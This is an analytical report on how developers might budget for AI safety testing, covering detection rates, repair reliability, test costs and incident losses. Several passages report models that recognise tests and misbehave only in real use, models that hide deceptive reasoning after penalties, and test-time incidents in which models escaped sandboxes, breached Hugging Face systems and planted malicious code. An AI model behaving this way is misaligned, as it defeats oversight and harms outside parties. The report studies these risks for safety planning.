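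Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the records from standard tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions often gave the tests away. The researchers' simulated conversations looked about as natural to the model as real ones, which is a strong reason to use them. It is harder to make tests for severe incidents look natural. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models, so a model could reasonably suspect that any such task is a test.

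Suppose a flawed model recognises 99% of tests as tests and behaves well in all of them. In the worked example, *d* would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the best testing budget would be zero.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, use game theory to show what such a system does to testing. In their model, a company runs 1,000 tests on a system and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never misbehaves in the tests. They consider several kinds of system:

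- If the system misbehaves at random 1% of the time, it has less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of passing.
- If it can't tell tests from real use but chooses how often to misbehave so as to do the most harm, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It then passes 37% of the time and misbehaves about ten times after release.
- If it recognises every test, it always passes, and the company learns nothing about how it will behave.

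In the second case, doubling the number of tests would halve the number of times the system misbehaves after release, to about five. The extra tests are therefore still useful, even though the chance of passing would stay at 37%.

When the system can tell tests from real use only some of the time, what the tests can catch depends on where the clues are. If real use often contains a clue that no test could contain, the system can behave well until it sees that clue. Such a system passes every test, so *d* is zero however many tests the company buys. If the clues are in the tests instead, a task without any clues is probably real, so the system may misbehave there, and a test realistic enough to contain no clues can catch it. Kovařík and colleagues present these cases as simple illustrations, but the cases give a developer good reason to spend money on making its tests more realistic before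 it buys more of them.

It is less clear how often recognising a test changes what current models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes an Anthropic model that hardly ever misbehaved in tests, but did so more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

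### Whether findings lead to repairs that last

There is much less evidence about *r*. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned shows that test results can stop a release, but Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after an outside tester had seen it read files outside its sandbox. We can't estimate a probability from a few public cases. We would need a full list of serious findings, including the ones that changed nothing, and outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to disclose.

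The repair probability may also fall as testing improves, because someone has to check every finding. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) discusses a two-week search in which Claude Opus 4.6 examined nearly 6,000 files of code from the Firefox browser. The search produced 112 reports containing 22 real vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. The code's maintainers therefore had to read about five reports for each real vulnerability. If AI makes such reports much cheaper to produce, checking them may become the main constraint, and a developer would then do better to hire people to deal with findings than to buy more tests.

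A flaw can persist after developers know about it. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. A developer relying on that forecast would have thought the problem was nearly gone, but after release the rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

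A repair can also hide a flaw from the tests without removing it. In *AuditBench*, training the models not to confess made them confess far less often, but they kept their hidden behaviours. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised its o3 model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually learned to hide the signs of that reasoning but kept the bad behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the same concern about OpenAI's training against scheming (covertly pursuing aims of the model's own). The training reduced covert behaviour in tests, but it also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

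Suppose a developer believes that 80% of its repairs work, but half of those only hide the flaw. The true *r* is then 40%. In the worked example, this halves the value of every test and lowers the best number of tests from about 3,690 to about 3,000. The remaining expected loss rises from $11 million to $31 million. Retesting would reveal the difference only if the developer used tests that had played no part in the repair.

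## What a test costs

In the worked example, every test cost $1,000. Real tests cost anything from a few cents to millions of dollars, and running them is only part of the bill. Someone has to build each test and judge its results, testing may delay the release, and the test itself can do harm. The marginal cost, *c*, has four parts:

*c* = running cost + judging cost + cost of delay + expected harm

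This formula excludes the cost of building a test because that cost is fixed, however many times the developer runs the test.

### Why building costs stay out of the marginal rule

Developing a biology benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, puts the cost at about $0.4 million for VCT, a set of virology questions, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which covers biology research more broadly.

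Money already spent on building a test should not affect how many tests a developer runs. Suppose the developer in the worked example has already spent $2 million building the test. Spreading that over the 3,690 tests it plans to run would add $542 to the price of each. At $1,542 a test, the formula gives only about 3,260 tests. The 430 tests left out would have cost $430,000 and averted about $540,000 of expected loss.

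The cost of building the test matters when the developer is deciding whether to build it. Running it 3,690 times costs $3.7 million and averts about $39 million in harm, so the test is worthwhile if it costs less than about $35 million to build.

Other costs are fixed for each model. Before METR measures the length of the software tasks a new model can handle, its staff set up access to the model, try it on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. They repeat these steps for each new model, but not for each run of the same model.

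A developer can spread the cost of a benchmark over many models, but METR points out that new models beat most benchmarks within months. If a $2.9 million benchmark is useful for ten models, it costs $290,000 per model, not counting the cost of running it.

### Running costs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, which encourages researchers to share evaluation results.

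Costs vary widely around that average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that a single task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, cost between 8 cents and $32, depending on the model and scaffold. Paying more doesn't reliably get better results. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, one agent cost $2,828 and solved 28.5% of the tasks, while another cost $1,686 and solved 57.6%. A developer that wants to know the most a model can do may therefore learn more by trying a second scaffold than by spending more on the first.

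Fixed question sets are much easier to shorten than agent tests. Researchers have cut the computing needed for some question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent tests, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5. Agent tests have fewer tasks to begin with, and each task requires a long run.

Even that smaller saving comes from a method that suits safety testing poorly. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved, which preserved the ranking of agents but predicted their actual scores much less well. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs the actual score. It also needs the tasks that almost no earlier agent could solve, because those are most likely to reveal a new ability.

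In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) shortened the runs instead. They trained software on earlier agents' runs to predict whether a new run would succeed, and stopped the run once the prediction reached a high enough confidence. This saved 13% to 26% of the steps and changed agents' success rates by only one or two percentage points on average. The method probably works least well when an agent solves a task in a way no earlier agent did, and safety testers would particularly want to see those runs.

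#### The last hour of a long test

Long tasks cost much more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 tasks each, with a three-hour limit per task. The average cost per task was $48 across all models, and ranged from $3.71 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 to $397 for GPT-6 Astra. Running all 77 tasks cost $285 with Hunyuan hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra. Including spending on unsolved tasks, each solved task cost between $19 and $838, depending on the model.

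The cost of finding one more success rose steeply during the three hours:

| Hour | Share of spending | Share of successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 58% | $90 |
| Second | 31% | 21% | About $430 |
| Third | 51% | 21% | $708 |

Later steps cost more because the agent sends the model a longer record of its work each time. Li and colleagues left out the discounts that companies often give for resending the same text, so the real increase in cost is probably smaller. The average over all three hours, about $290 per success, does not show this increase.

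At least 83% of each model's budget went to tasks that it never solved. In a safety test, that spending can still be informative, because a failure is some evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. The cost per success therefore overstates the cost of learning something.

AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success at different limits on how long an agent may work. This cost is high when the limit is very low, because few attempts succeed, and when it is very high, because a lot of money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is good for demonstrating an ability that the tester already suspects the agent has, but it could be too low to reveal the hardest abilities.

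### Repeating tests and judging the results

A single run is often weak evidence of an agent's reliability. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one run to 25% when it has to succeed eight times in a row. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from about $40,000 to about $320,000.

A safety tester can often spend less than this by stopping at the first success, because an attacker may need a model to succeed only once. If each attempt has an independent 25% chance of success, a tester who stops at the first success or after eight attempts needs 3.6 attempts on average. If the developer treats a set of eight attempts as one test, it has to use both the cost and the detection probability of the whole set.

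Grading a test can cost more than running it. PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and uses another AI model to grade the results. Running one agent costs about $400 a paper. Grading costs $66 a paper with OpenAI's o3-mini but about $830 with its larger model o1, so the choice of grader can raise the total from about $466 to about $1,230 a paper.

People also have to check some of the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per model, six for each task. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people then review them. The news site The Decoder reported that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour for skilled programming work in another study. At that rate, spending 15 minutes checking each run would cost $37,500, and checking a tenth of them would cost $3,750.

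### Tests for dangerous abilities

Most of the figures so far come from tests of general ability, but automated hacking tests cost about as much. AISI spent about $10 a run on average and never more than $60, even with a limit of 50 million tokens. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to nearly $100. The total grows large because testers need many tasks and several attempts at each.

AISI's simulated network attacks are longer. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder. AISI averaged ten runs per model, which comes to about $850.

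Expert testers cost more. At $150 an hour, an expert's eight-hour day costs $1,200, close to the price of a test in the worked example. Specialists in biological weapons may well charge more than programmers.

Human studies are the most expensive tests. In 2025, METR and Active Site, a research group, recruited 153 novices to do basic laboratory work over eight weeks, some with AI and some with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI helped at some steps but did not significantly increase the number of people who completed all three core tasks.

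That is about $12,400 per participant, but one more participant would have cost less, because most of the costs were fixed. METR says adding another AI model would also be fairly easy once the participants are there.

Judging is a large job in such studies too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It involved 527 red teams and 67 experts who judged the results without knowing which teams had used AI. If two experts each spent two hours on every team's work at $150 an hour, judging alone would cost about $316,000.

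The next table lists these prices and, in the last column, the lowest detection probability at which the first test of each kind is worth buying. In the worked example, testing could avert at most $40 million, so the first test of any kind is worth $40 million times its detection probability.

| Test | Cost | Lowest worthwhile detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| One AISI hacking run | $10 | 1 in 4 million |
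| One simulated network attack | $85 | 1 in 470,000 |
| One day of an expert's time | $1,200 | 1 in 33,000 |
| The Active Site trial | $1.9 million | 1 in 21 |

A hacking run is worth paying for even if it is very unlikely to find anything, but a human trial has to be far more informative to justify its cost. It can be if it measures something that no automated test can. SecureBio suggests using a trial's results to identify which benchmark scores predict real help to human users. Developers could then run those benchmarks on each new model, spreading the trial's fixed cost over many cheap tests.

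### Two price trends

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examines the cost of running benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and did more reasoning before answering. Overall, the cost of running benchmarks stayed about the same or rose.

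Developers mostly pay the rising price for safety tests, because they have to test the model they are about to release. Testing a cheaper model with last year's abilities wouldn't show what the new one can do. The table recalculates the worked example for a year later, changing only the price of the test.

| Model tested | Cost of a test | Tests to buy | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's best model | $1,000 | 3,689 | $3.7 million |
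| Next year's cheap model with the same abilities | $100 to $200 | 5,991 to 5,298 | $0.6 million to $1.1 million |
| Next year's best model | $3,000 to $18,000 | 2,590 to 799 | $7.8 million to $14.4 million |

A higher price per test means a larger budget but fewer tests. A developer that kept its budget at $3.7 million could afford only about 1,230 tests at $3,000 each, or about 205 at $18,000 each.

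At the more recent prices in Li and colleagues' experiment, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, cost nearly six times as much per task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved 37 tasks, compared with Sol's 32. Testing doesn't get more expensive with every release, though, because small, cheap models cost little to test.

Attackers can wait for AI models to become cheaper to run. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, cost $1.19 instead of $85, although it didn't get as far as the Claude models. Cottier argues in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that falling prices are a reason to pay for expensive tests early. These tests might cost millions of dollars a year, but they show what many more people will soon be able to afford.

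### What delay costs

Suppose a developer loses $5 million for each day of delay and can run 100 tests a day. Each test then adds $50,000 in delay costs, which is 50 times the $1,000 it costs to run. In the worked example, *c* rises to $51,000. The first test is worth only $40,000, so the best number of tests is zero.

If the developer has enough computers to run all 3,690 tests on the same day, testing delays the release by one day however many tests the developer runs, so the delay becomes a fixed cost of $5 million. After paying for the delay and the tests, the developer is still about $30 million better off than with no testing.

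Tests can run in parallel when none of them needs another's result and there are enough computers and people to run them. Automated runs usually meet these conditions, but tests have to run in sequence when a red team is following up on an earlier discovery or the developer has to repair a flaw before testing again. A single run also takes time. Bowley reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Claude Opus 4.6's best run on one of AISI's simulated attacks took around ten hours.

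Staff reviews and unreliable equipment can delay a test longer than the runs themselves. METR says its 1,000 or so runs should take about a day in theory, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the testing system breaks down, some tasks need fixing, and staff have to review suspicious runs. At $5 million a day, two weeks would cost $70 million, so paying for more reviewers or a more reliable system could be worth much more than finding cheaper runs.

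A test delays a release only if the developer has to hold the release for it. During Anthropic's six-week postponement of its newest model, for example, any test that finished within those six weeks would have added no delay. Developers can also test earlier versions of a model during training, although they may need to repeat some tests on the final version. If customers buy the product later rather than not at all, a day of delay costs less than a day's profit.

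Human trials are hard to fit in before a release. Delaying a release by eight weeks at $5 million a day would cost $280 million, nearly 150 times what the Active Site trial cost. METR notes that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. It proposes running trials about every six months, separately from individual releases, to check whether the benchmarks are reliable. If a trial finds a problem, the developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model that is already in use. That doesn't work if the harm in the meantime could be very large, or if people can download the model, because the developer can't take it back.

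### Harm done by the test itself

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that month in which a model tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code.

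OpenAI and AISI had both reduced the models' safeguards to find out what the models could do. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that OpenAI did so intentionally, and AISI had also deliberately given its models internet access. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own cybersecurity tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

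The developer should include a test's expected harm in *c*. If a test has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm, it adds $100. In the worked example, *c* rises from $1,000 to $1,100 and the best number of tests falls from about 3,690 to 3,590. For a hacking run that costs $10, the same $100 of expected harm would be ten times the running cost.

If the possible harm were $1 billion instead, it would add $10,000 to the expected cost of each test, and the best number of tests would fall to about 1,290. A test with a small chance of causing a catastrophe can therefore be too expensive to run often.

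That chance is hard to estimate from the incidents so far. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 runs (about 8%), but no evidence of real-world harm. If one in 1,000 runs with such actions caused $10 million of harm, the expected harm would be about $820 for every run in the test. Unsanctioned actions could be much rarer in other tests, because faulty instructions in some of AISI's runs led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended limits.

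The harm also includes the cost of dealing with the incident. OpenAI isolated the model that was mainly responsible, delayed the training of its most advanced models and strengthened its security. These steps could easily cost more than running the test did.

Running many tests at once may increase the risk. In both incidents, agents in separate runs left messages that other agents found and used. A developer that runs thousands of tests in parallel to avoid delay therefore has to isolate them from each other, and can't assume that each test's expected harm is the same as if it ran alone.

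A precaution can save more than it costs. If monitoring a test costs $50 and cuts the expected harm from $100 to $10, it saves a net $40. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and is tightening control of internet access. But restricting access can make a test less realistic. If it halved the detection probability in the worked example, the first test would be worth $20,000 less, so the developer should look first for precautions that don't weaken the test.

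Much of the harm from an accident falls on outsiders, so a developer that counts only its own losses will set *c* too low and may run too many dangerous tests.

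## What a severe incident costs

The worked example assumes that a severe incident would cost $1 billion. To estimate the incident loss, *L*, for itself, a developer has to decide which harms to count, put a money value on each, and judge how far the harm would spread before anyone stopped it.

### Which losses to count

Governments already estimate what road crashes cost. In the *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), the US agency for truck and bus safety (FMCSA) counts medical care, lost productivity, legal and court costs, emergency services, insurance administration, workplace losses, property damage and delays to other drivers. It then adds a value for the deaths and injuries themselves. In 2023 dollars, the average fatal crash cost about $15.2 million, and the average crash with injuries but no deaths cost about $331,000.

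The losses from an AI incident would be similar. They could include deaths, injuries, damaged equipment, stolen money, and the cost of investigating the incident, fixing the model, and repairing anything it broke. Customers would lose the use of the system while it was offline. People who had never used it could also suffer, like the drivers stuck behind a crash.

Some of these losses overlap. Suppose a customer pays $10 for a service that is worth $15 to them and costs the developer $4 to provide. If the developer withdraws the service, the customer loses $5 and the developer loses $6, so the total loss is $11. Adding the customer's lost $15 to the developer's lost $10 of revenue would overstate the total as $25. Compensation only moves a loss from the victim to the developer, so it doesn't add to the total, but lawyers' fees do.

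### The value of a statistical life

The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026).

The figure comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If someone would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000, then 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) stresses that this is the value of reducing risk, not of life itself.

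Most of the evidence comes from wages, because employers have to pay people more to do dangerous jobs. In 2013 the department averaged nine wage studies and got $9.1 million in 2012 dollars, which it has since raised for inflation and higher incomes. It left out two studies because their estimates, about $22 million and $36 million, seemed implausibly high. The true figure could easily be different, but even doubling *L* would add only about $0.7 million to the budget in the worked example.

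The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration values injuries as fractions of a statistical life. A "serious" injury counts as 10.5% of a death, or about $1.49 million at the current value, and a "critical" one as 59.3%, or about $8.4 million. These amounts don't include medical bills or lost work.

The table shows what a $1 billion incident might consist of. In this invented case, a flawed AI agent shuts down part of a city's power grid.

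| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| 40 deaths | $568 million |
| 100 serious injuries | $149 million |
| Damaged equipment and other property | $150 million |
| Emergency response, investigation and repair | $50 million |
| Lost use of the AI system | $40 million |
| Disruption to businesses outside the city | $40 million |
| **Total** | **$997 million** |

Deaths and injuries make up 72% of the total, so an estimate that included only property and repairs would miss most of the loss.

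The official value is least reliable for the extreme disasters that may account for most of the average loss. The department assumes that people will pay twice as much to remove twice the risk, but it warns that this stops being true once the payment is a large part of someone's income. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of killing one person in ten. Each person's risk of dying is then 0.5%, and at $14.2 million per statistical life, each should be willing to pay $71,000 to remove it, but many people don't have that much.

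### Objections to adding lives and money

Many people think it is wrong to put a price on human life. Oxford University Press' *Cost-benefit analysis* describes one version of this objection, that a life has infinite value, and points out that it would then be hard to explain why saving ten lives is better than saving one. An infinite *L* would also make the marginal rule useless, because every test with any chance of preventing a death would be worth its price and the developer would never stop testing.

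A developer can avoid setting a price on a life in advance by listing what testing costs per death prevented. Suppose the incident in the worked example would kill 50 people and do no other harm. The first test costs $1,000 and prevents 0.002 expected deaths, which is $500,000 per death. After 2,000 tests, the next one costs about $3.7 million per death prevented, and after about 3,350 it costs $14.2 million. The developer still has to choose when to stop, but the list shows the value each choice places on a life. Stopping after 2,000 tests, for example, would in effect value a life at about a quarter of the official figure.

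Leaving lives out of the calculation is worse, because the calculation still includes the cost of testing. *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the money value of health benefits when it set air pollution limits. If an AI regulator did the same, a test that prevented deaths but no property damage would appear to have a cost and no benefit.

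The philosopher John Broome accepts that lives need a value but objects to basing it on what people will pay. Rich people can pay more for safety than poor people, so this method can count a poor person's death as a smaller loss. His paper *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for valuing lives this way in 2023 without correcting for differences in wealth. The agency relied on the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which approves of a change if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. He argues that economists discredited this criterion 70 years ago and that comparing different people's wellbeing is unavoidable.

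The Department of Transportation partly avoids the problem by using the same value for everyone in the United States, whatever their age or income. But an AI incident could kill people in many countries, and a developer that used each country's willingness to pay would value some users' lives far less than others'.

### Where laws set the threshold

Two US states and one bill in Congress define how much harm makes an AI incident severe.

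California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
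- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definition. Its earlier threshold was 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

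The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has much lower thresholds. It covers conduct that an AI system's developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down such a system. The bill excludes events during red-teaming and other structured testing, so it isn't clear whether it would cover a model that broke out of a test, as some did in July 2026.

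The next table converts each threshold into a minimum *L*, at $14.2 million per death. Neither state law defines a serious injury, so the table uses FMCSA's value for one. The last column gives the best number of tests if *L* equals that minimum and everything else stays as in the worked example.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Minimum *L* | Tests to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 serious injuries | California and New York | $76 million | 1,112 |
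| $100 million of economic damage | Kill Switch bill | $100 million | 1,386 |
| 10 deaths | Kill Switch bill | $142 million | 1,737 |
| 51 deaths | California and New York | $724 million | 3,366 |
| Just over $1 billion of property damage | California and New York | $1 billion | 3,689 |

The first test is worth buying in every row, since it pays for itself whenever *L* is above $25 million.

The state laws set separate thresholds for casualties and property damage. An incident that killed exactly 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would cost $1.71 billion but meet neither threshold. An incident that seriously injured 51 people would meet the casualty threshold, at a cost of perhaps $76 million. A developer therefore can't assume that an incident below both thresholds is minor.

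Both state laws also exclude falls in the value of shares. It makes sense to exclude them from *L* too. A company's share price falls partly because investors expect the incident to lead to repairs, lawsuits and lost business, so including the fall would count those costs twice.

These laws and the bill also cover some incidents regardless of how much damage they do. SB 53 requires developers to report any loss of control of a model that injures someone. The Kill Switch bill includes any interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, even if nobody is hurt. Such events may be important warnings, but they don't help much in estimating the average cost of a severe incident. The casualty and damage thresholds give only the minimum cost of an incident that meets them.

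### How the loss grows with use

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) gives an invented example of a bank that uses AI to decide on loan applications. The AI makes an error in 3% of its decisions, 85% of those errors take effect before anyone stops them, and each error that takes effect costs $50,000. The expected loss per application is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275. With 1,000 applications a month, the expected loss is about $1.3 million a month.

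If a test led to a repair that halved the error rate, it would save this bank about $640,000 a month. A bank with 10,000 applications would save ten times as much from the same test. With human review, however, the larger bank would have to pay people to check ten times as many applications. In the example, reviewers catch 85% of errors and save $1.05 million a month, at a cost of $100,000.

For a flaw that does a little harm each time someone uses the model, the incident loss is roughly:

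*L* = average harm per use × uses per day × days until someone stops it

Suppose the average harm is $1 per use and the developer takes five days to notice the flaw and withdraw the model. The table applies these figures to models that differ only in how much people use them.

| Uses per day | Incident loss | Value of the first test | Tests to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | $1 billion | $40,000 | 3,689 |
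| 20 million | $100 million | $4,000 | 1,386 |
| 5 million | $25 million | $1,000 | 0 |
| 1 million | $5 million | $200 | 0 |

Thousands of tests that would waste money on a niche model are worth paying for on a widely used one, because a single test protects every copy. The developer of a niche model may still benefit from testing if it builds on a larger model that somebody else has tested, although its own changes could introduce new flaws. By the same formula, withdrawing the most popular model in half a day would cut the loss from $1 billion to $100 million.

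Companies that share a model are also more likely to have losses at the same time. Imagine 1,000 companies that would each lose $1 million from a severe flaw. If each used a separate system with an independent 5% chance of a flaw, about 50 would lose the money, and the number would rarely be below 36 or above 64. If they all used the same model, with the same 5% chance of a flaw, there would be a 95% chance that no company lost money and a 5% chance that all 1,000 did. The expected loss is $50 million either way, but an insurer could plan for the first case much more easily than the second.

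Testing is worth far more when companies share a model than when each has a separate system. The first test costs $1,000 in either case. It would reduce expected losses by $40 if run on one company's separate system, and by $40,000 if run on the shared model. The companies that share a model face the worst possible outcome, but testing can also protect them at the lowest cost.

The expected loss from some kinds of incident levels off as use grows. Suppose each user has a one-in-100-million chance of using a flaw to cause a catastrophe, after which the developer withdraws the model. The chance of a catastrophe is about 1% with 1 million users, nearly 10% with 10 million, and 63% with 100 million, so growing from 100 million to a billion users can raise the expected loss by only about 58%. For this kind of misuse, a developer can justify almost as much testing at 100 million users as at a billion.

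### What the records leave out

Srivastava and Sah point out that public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database, favour highly visible events. Estimates of *L* based on these collections can therefore be badly distorted. If a database contained 100 incidents that cost $10 million each but missed 900 that cost $100,000 each, its average would be $10 million, while the true average would be $1.09 million.

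The databases also don't record how many AI systems were in use without causing harm. Twenty incidents would be alarming among 50 systems but might not be among 50,000. Records of near misses, in which someone catches a failure before it does harm, would help to show how often systems fail. Aviation has a long-established confidential system for reporting near misses, but Srivastava and Sah find that reporting is less standardised in medical AI and content moderation.

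The new state laws in California and New York will help only a little. Incident reports must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but neither law requires an estimate of the total loss. Individual reports are exempt from public records laws, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on anonymised annual summaries, which California is due to publish from 2027 and New York from 2028.

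Insurance premiums could eventually provide another estimate, since insurers must price expected losses. Srivastava and Sah suggest basing AI liability premiums partly on how likely a failure is to take effect before someone can stop it. That likelihood depends on visible features such as human approval and emergency shutdown. However, premiums would reflect only the losses the policy covers.

### Reconstructing the Knight Capital failure

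On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old, unused code. The system lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The loss used up nearly all of the firm's capital, and another company later bought the firm.

Srivastava and Sah use this case to show how much better testing might have saved. Their formula is:

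expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm × loss if it does

The analysis assumed that the firm's maximum exposure was $500 million and that a failure had a 90% chance of causing harm, because the trading was almost fully automatic. It then set the expected loss equal to the actual loss of $440 million, which gives a 98% chance of failure. If better testing had cut the chance of failure to 10%, the expected loss would have been 0.1 × 0.9 × $500 million = $45 million.

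Srivastava and Sah calculated the 98% chance of failure from a loss that had already happened, so it isn't evidence of how likely the failure was beforehand. A single accident can't show whether its probability was 98% or 1%. If it was 1% and testing had reduced it in the same proportion, the testing would have averted about $4 million instead of $396 million. The result is also very sensitive to the assumed exposure of $500 million. Using the actual loss of $440 million instead would make the chance of failure 111%, which is impossible.

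The 10% is an assumption too. Srivastava and Sah list some improvements, such as trying the software on a small scale first, but they don't estimate how often these would have found the error or what they would have cost. So the example can't show how much Knight should have spent on testing.

They also consider better oversight, including a switch that could stop trading within five minutes. They assume this would have cut the chance of harm after a failure from 0.9 to 0.15, leaving an expected loss of about $74 million. They argue from this that Knight should have moved money from improving its software to controlling how it was used. Their figures don't establish that, because testing reduces the loss slightly more and they don't say how much testing would cost.

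The speed of the loss is more solid evidence for a shutdown switch. Knight lost an average of $9.8 million a minute, so stopping after five minutes at that rate would have limited the loss to about $49 million, whatever the chance of failure had been. The same calculation could apply to an AI agent that trades or moves money automatically. The estimates of what testing would have found apply much less well to AI, because Knight's system followed rules that programmers had written, and engineers could look directly for the configuration error that caused the loss. A modern AI model learns its behaviour from data, and its developer may not know what to look for.

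## Setting a budget when the probability of an incident is unknown

A developer can't estimate the flaw probability, *p*, by counting severe AI incidents, because they are too rare to give a frequency. A health service, by contrast, can estimate within weeks how common an infection is by testing people and counting the results. If 2% of people are infected and a test misses a quarter of infections, 1,000 random tests will find about 15.

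Suppose developers had released 60 comparable models and none had caused a severe incident. By the rule of three, the chance that a released model has a severe flaw would probably be below 5%, but we couldn't tell from this record whether it was 4% or one in a million.

### Where estimates of the flaw probability come from

Expert surveys are one source of probability estimates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a slightly different version of the question, the mean was 50.5%. People who choose to attend a talk on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most. *Artificial General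 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also warns that the choice of respondents and the wording of questions can change survey results a good deal.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts estimated that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion of damage.

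Forecasting panels also include superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) come from a survey in May and June 2026. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
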